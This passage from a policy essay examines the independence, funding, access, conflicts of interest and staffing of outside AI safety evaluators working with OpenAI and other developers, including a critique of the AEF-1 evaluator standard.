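| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce is unpaid and controls its report, apart from redactions; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Partly |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations | Yes, though each has a different question |
| Openness about methods, access and findings, with time-limited redactions for specific reasons | Apollo and Transluce can explain their limits, but OpenAI can redact more broadly | Partly |
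| Protection from retaliation, and secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to the board's safety committee, but further access depends on OpenAI | Mostly not |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, records and staff | No |

The letter's signatories include people from METR and Transluce, who would benefit from better access, but also academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. All signed in a personal capacity.

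AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR does work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a good reason to keep an evaluator away from the design of an unreleased model, but a poor reason for a company to choose which employees can describe how a safety decision was made, since an interviewer can ask about that without learning how the model works.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi noted that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge, and thought the company might be retreating from that stronger commitment.

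By early December, Apollo was publicly criticising the terms of its work with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company while relying on it for access, though criticising the terms at the start of a project is easier than publishing a damaging finding at the end, when the company is deciding whether to renew.

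None of the four agreements covers the staffing, skills or authority of OpenAI's safety team. thezvi also pointed out that none of the assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The planned second assessment by Transluce may come closest, because OpenAI has said it will include information on how test results inform release decisions. That could show whether anybody acts on the safety staff's findings, but not whether there are enough staff to produce them in time.

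### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Under the standard, the company under review should not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator should clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR has used the checklist in its reports, and Transluce plans to use the same standard to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

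In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. He had already criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees, and people involved in the project had responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He noted that almost all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, that about a third cite the Forum's own circle, and that the standard ignores the long experience of other fields such as medicine.

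His first objection is that the question about jobs covers only current ones. AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under review or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month or hopes to start next month can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its contributors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of reviewers with ties to the developers they evaluated. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. One of the evaluators in METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job.

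Someone negotiating for a job has a more direct reason to avoid giving offence than someone who has already left. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR apparently revealed them even though the checklist did not cover them. That was better than silence, but readers still had to decide how much to discount the study. It is also unclear which way the tie would bias the results, because evidence that Anthropic's research was speeding up might alarm regulators but please investors.

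The second objection is that AEF-1 prohibits control of an evaluator only by the company under review, not by its competitors. Evaluators need only disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire has an investor that could gain from bad news about OpenAI, while OpenAI is a possible buyer and a source of future work. These opposing interests do not necessarily cancel out.

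Bak-Coleman also considers the standard too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his invented example, an evaluator has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, who co-founded it. The siblings have asked their father to invest in the company, and he funds the evaluator's organisation through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these ties. The Forum would have a precedent for adding one, since the NRC was asking about relatives in a company's management in 1982.

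AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts can fairly be read to cover all these cases, but people under pressure tend to answer only what they are asked. The Forum could fix much of this by adding a few questions about work for the company in the past four years, discussions about a job there, and shares held by close relatives.

Bak-Coleman's objections about donors and future access are harder to answer. He argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator can publish those stakes only if its donors reveal them. The pressure to protect future access is a more difficult problem because disclosure doesn't remove it. METR's footnote shows that evaluators can recognize this pressure, report it honestly and still feel it.

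Refusing payment does not remove every commercial interest either. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce has a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Such firms could gain if a developer's own monitoring or testing looked weak. This interest probably matters much less than the need for access, but evaluators should disclose it alongside their funding.

Bak-Coleman also cites a policy of two American heart associations that goes beyond disclosure. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The same rule would suit an AI evaluator who is negotiating a job.

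### Money, access and the right to publish

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay evaluators. This addresses evaluators' fear of losing a client and would fit the Forum's demand that they remain funded after an unflattering report. But central payment was only part of the reform in Gujarat. And METR and Transluce already refuse fees from OpenAI, so for them a pool would mainly replace donations and free computing credits, and it would not give them inside access to developers.

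The pool's managers would also need to be independent. If the developers appointed them, the managers might give no work to an evaluator that had offended one company. Managers chosen by a regulator or a university would be a better safeguard, especially if they also assigned evaluators to companies. A company could then object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but could not pick the one it liked.

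A legal right of access would do more than money to remove the threat of not being invited back. Legislators could give that right to approved private evaluators or to government inspectors. They could also protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, as requested in the Forum's letter. Without that protection, a small nonprofit might drop a finding because it could not afford a court case, even one it expected to win.

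Government evaluators stationed inside companies, like the NRC's resident inspectors, would not need an invitation. But governments have their own interests. CNA reports that the Trump administration has promoted outside evaluation as a way to advance AI safely without slowing it down, and an official who shares that aim may be reluctant to recommend a pause. The auditor of Twitter's security felt pressure in the other direction, from a regulator that expected to find faults. Government evaluators would need published criteria and the freedom to report either result.

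Governments would also compete with developers for staff. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator may end up judging a former colleague's work. A waiting period would help if it were short enough not to deter specialists from working for evaluators.

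Publication rights are the easiest to grant and are already improving. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, the evaluators could not disclose redactions without permission. By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to redact less, since a report that repeatedly mentions missing evidence would look bad.

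A reader who learns that evidence is missing still does not know what it was, so the evaluator should be able to send the complete report to a regulator and the company at the same time, as the overseer at Millstone did. Evaluators could also agree in advance that a company may never redact certain facts that would not reveal how a model works, such as the number of people interviewed, the date of each data request and the reason for each refusal.

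Using several reviewers helps most when they examine the same thing. Suppose a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of missing a fault. If two reviewers look for it separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss it 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks, so a fault that falls within only one assessor's task would still have a 30 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Even two reviewers of the same subject may make the same mistake if they rely on data selected by the same people at OpenAI.

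OpenAI could improve on this with little effort by giving Apollo and METR one question in common and letting each choose its own sample of records. In its letter, the Forum already asks companies to let evaluators say where their conclusions differ. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Different tasks may justify different access, but a common minimum would stop a company from offering its best terms to the reviewer it expected to be most lenient.

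### Whether the evaluators have enough people

An evaluator's projects can also compete for its staff. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident ran from 29 July to 16 August and overlapped with its test of OpenAI's monitoring system. In October, six of its employees received access at Anthropic. In November, it published its study of Anthropic's research, and it then took on the examination of OpenAI's training run. Different people may have worked on these projects, but when a report doesn't mention a problem, a reader can't tell whether there was none or whether the person who might have found it was working at another company at the time.

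Apollo Research also has other work besides its four months at OpenAI. It tests models around their release, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a new office in Washington and plans to recruit researchers, policy staff and national security specialists in the second half of the year. The additional researchers will help with the testing workload, but the policy staff will not reduce it.

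Demand could grow much faster than these organisations can. If six developers each hosted two teams of six throughout the year, they would need 72 evaluators on site, or 90 in total after allowing for leave, sickness and training at the 80 per cent rate used earlier. If the evaluation organisations could not recruit that many, developers could choose between a long wait for an experienced team and a quick visit from an inexperienced one. Evaluation organisations should publish how many people worked on each assessment, for how many days, and which planned tests they dropped for lack of time.

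Readiness audits are less affected by the shortage of independent reviewers because people from other fields can do some of the work. A former nuclear inspector or naval exercise planner could check the roster, call the deputy at night and time the response. They would probably have fewer ties to AI developers than model evaluators do, and they would not need to see the source code. They would have to learn what an AI incident looks like, which a specialist from METR or Apollo could teach them.
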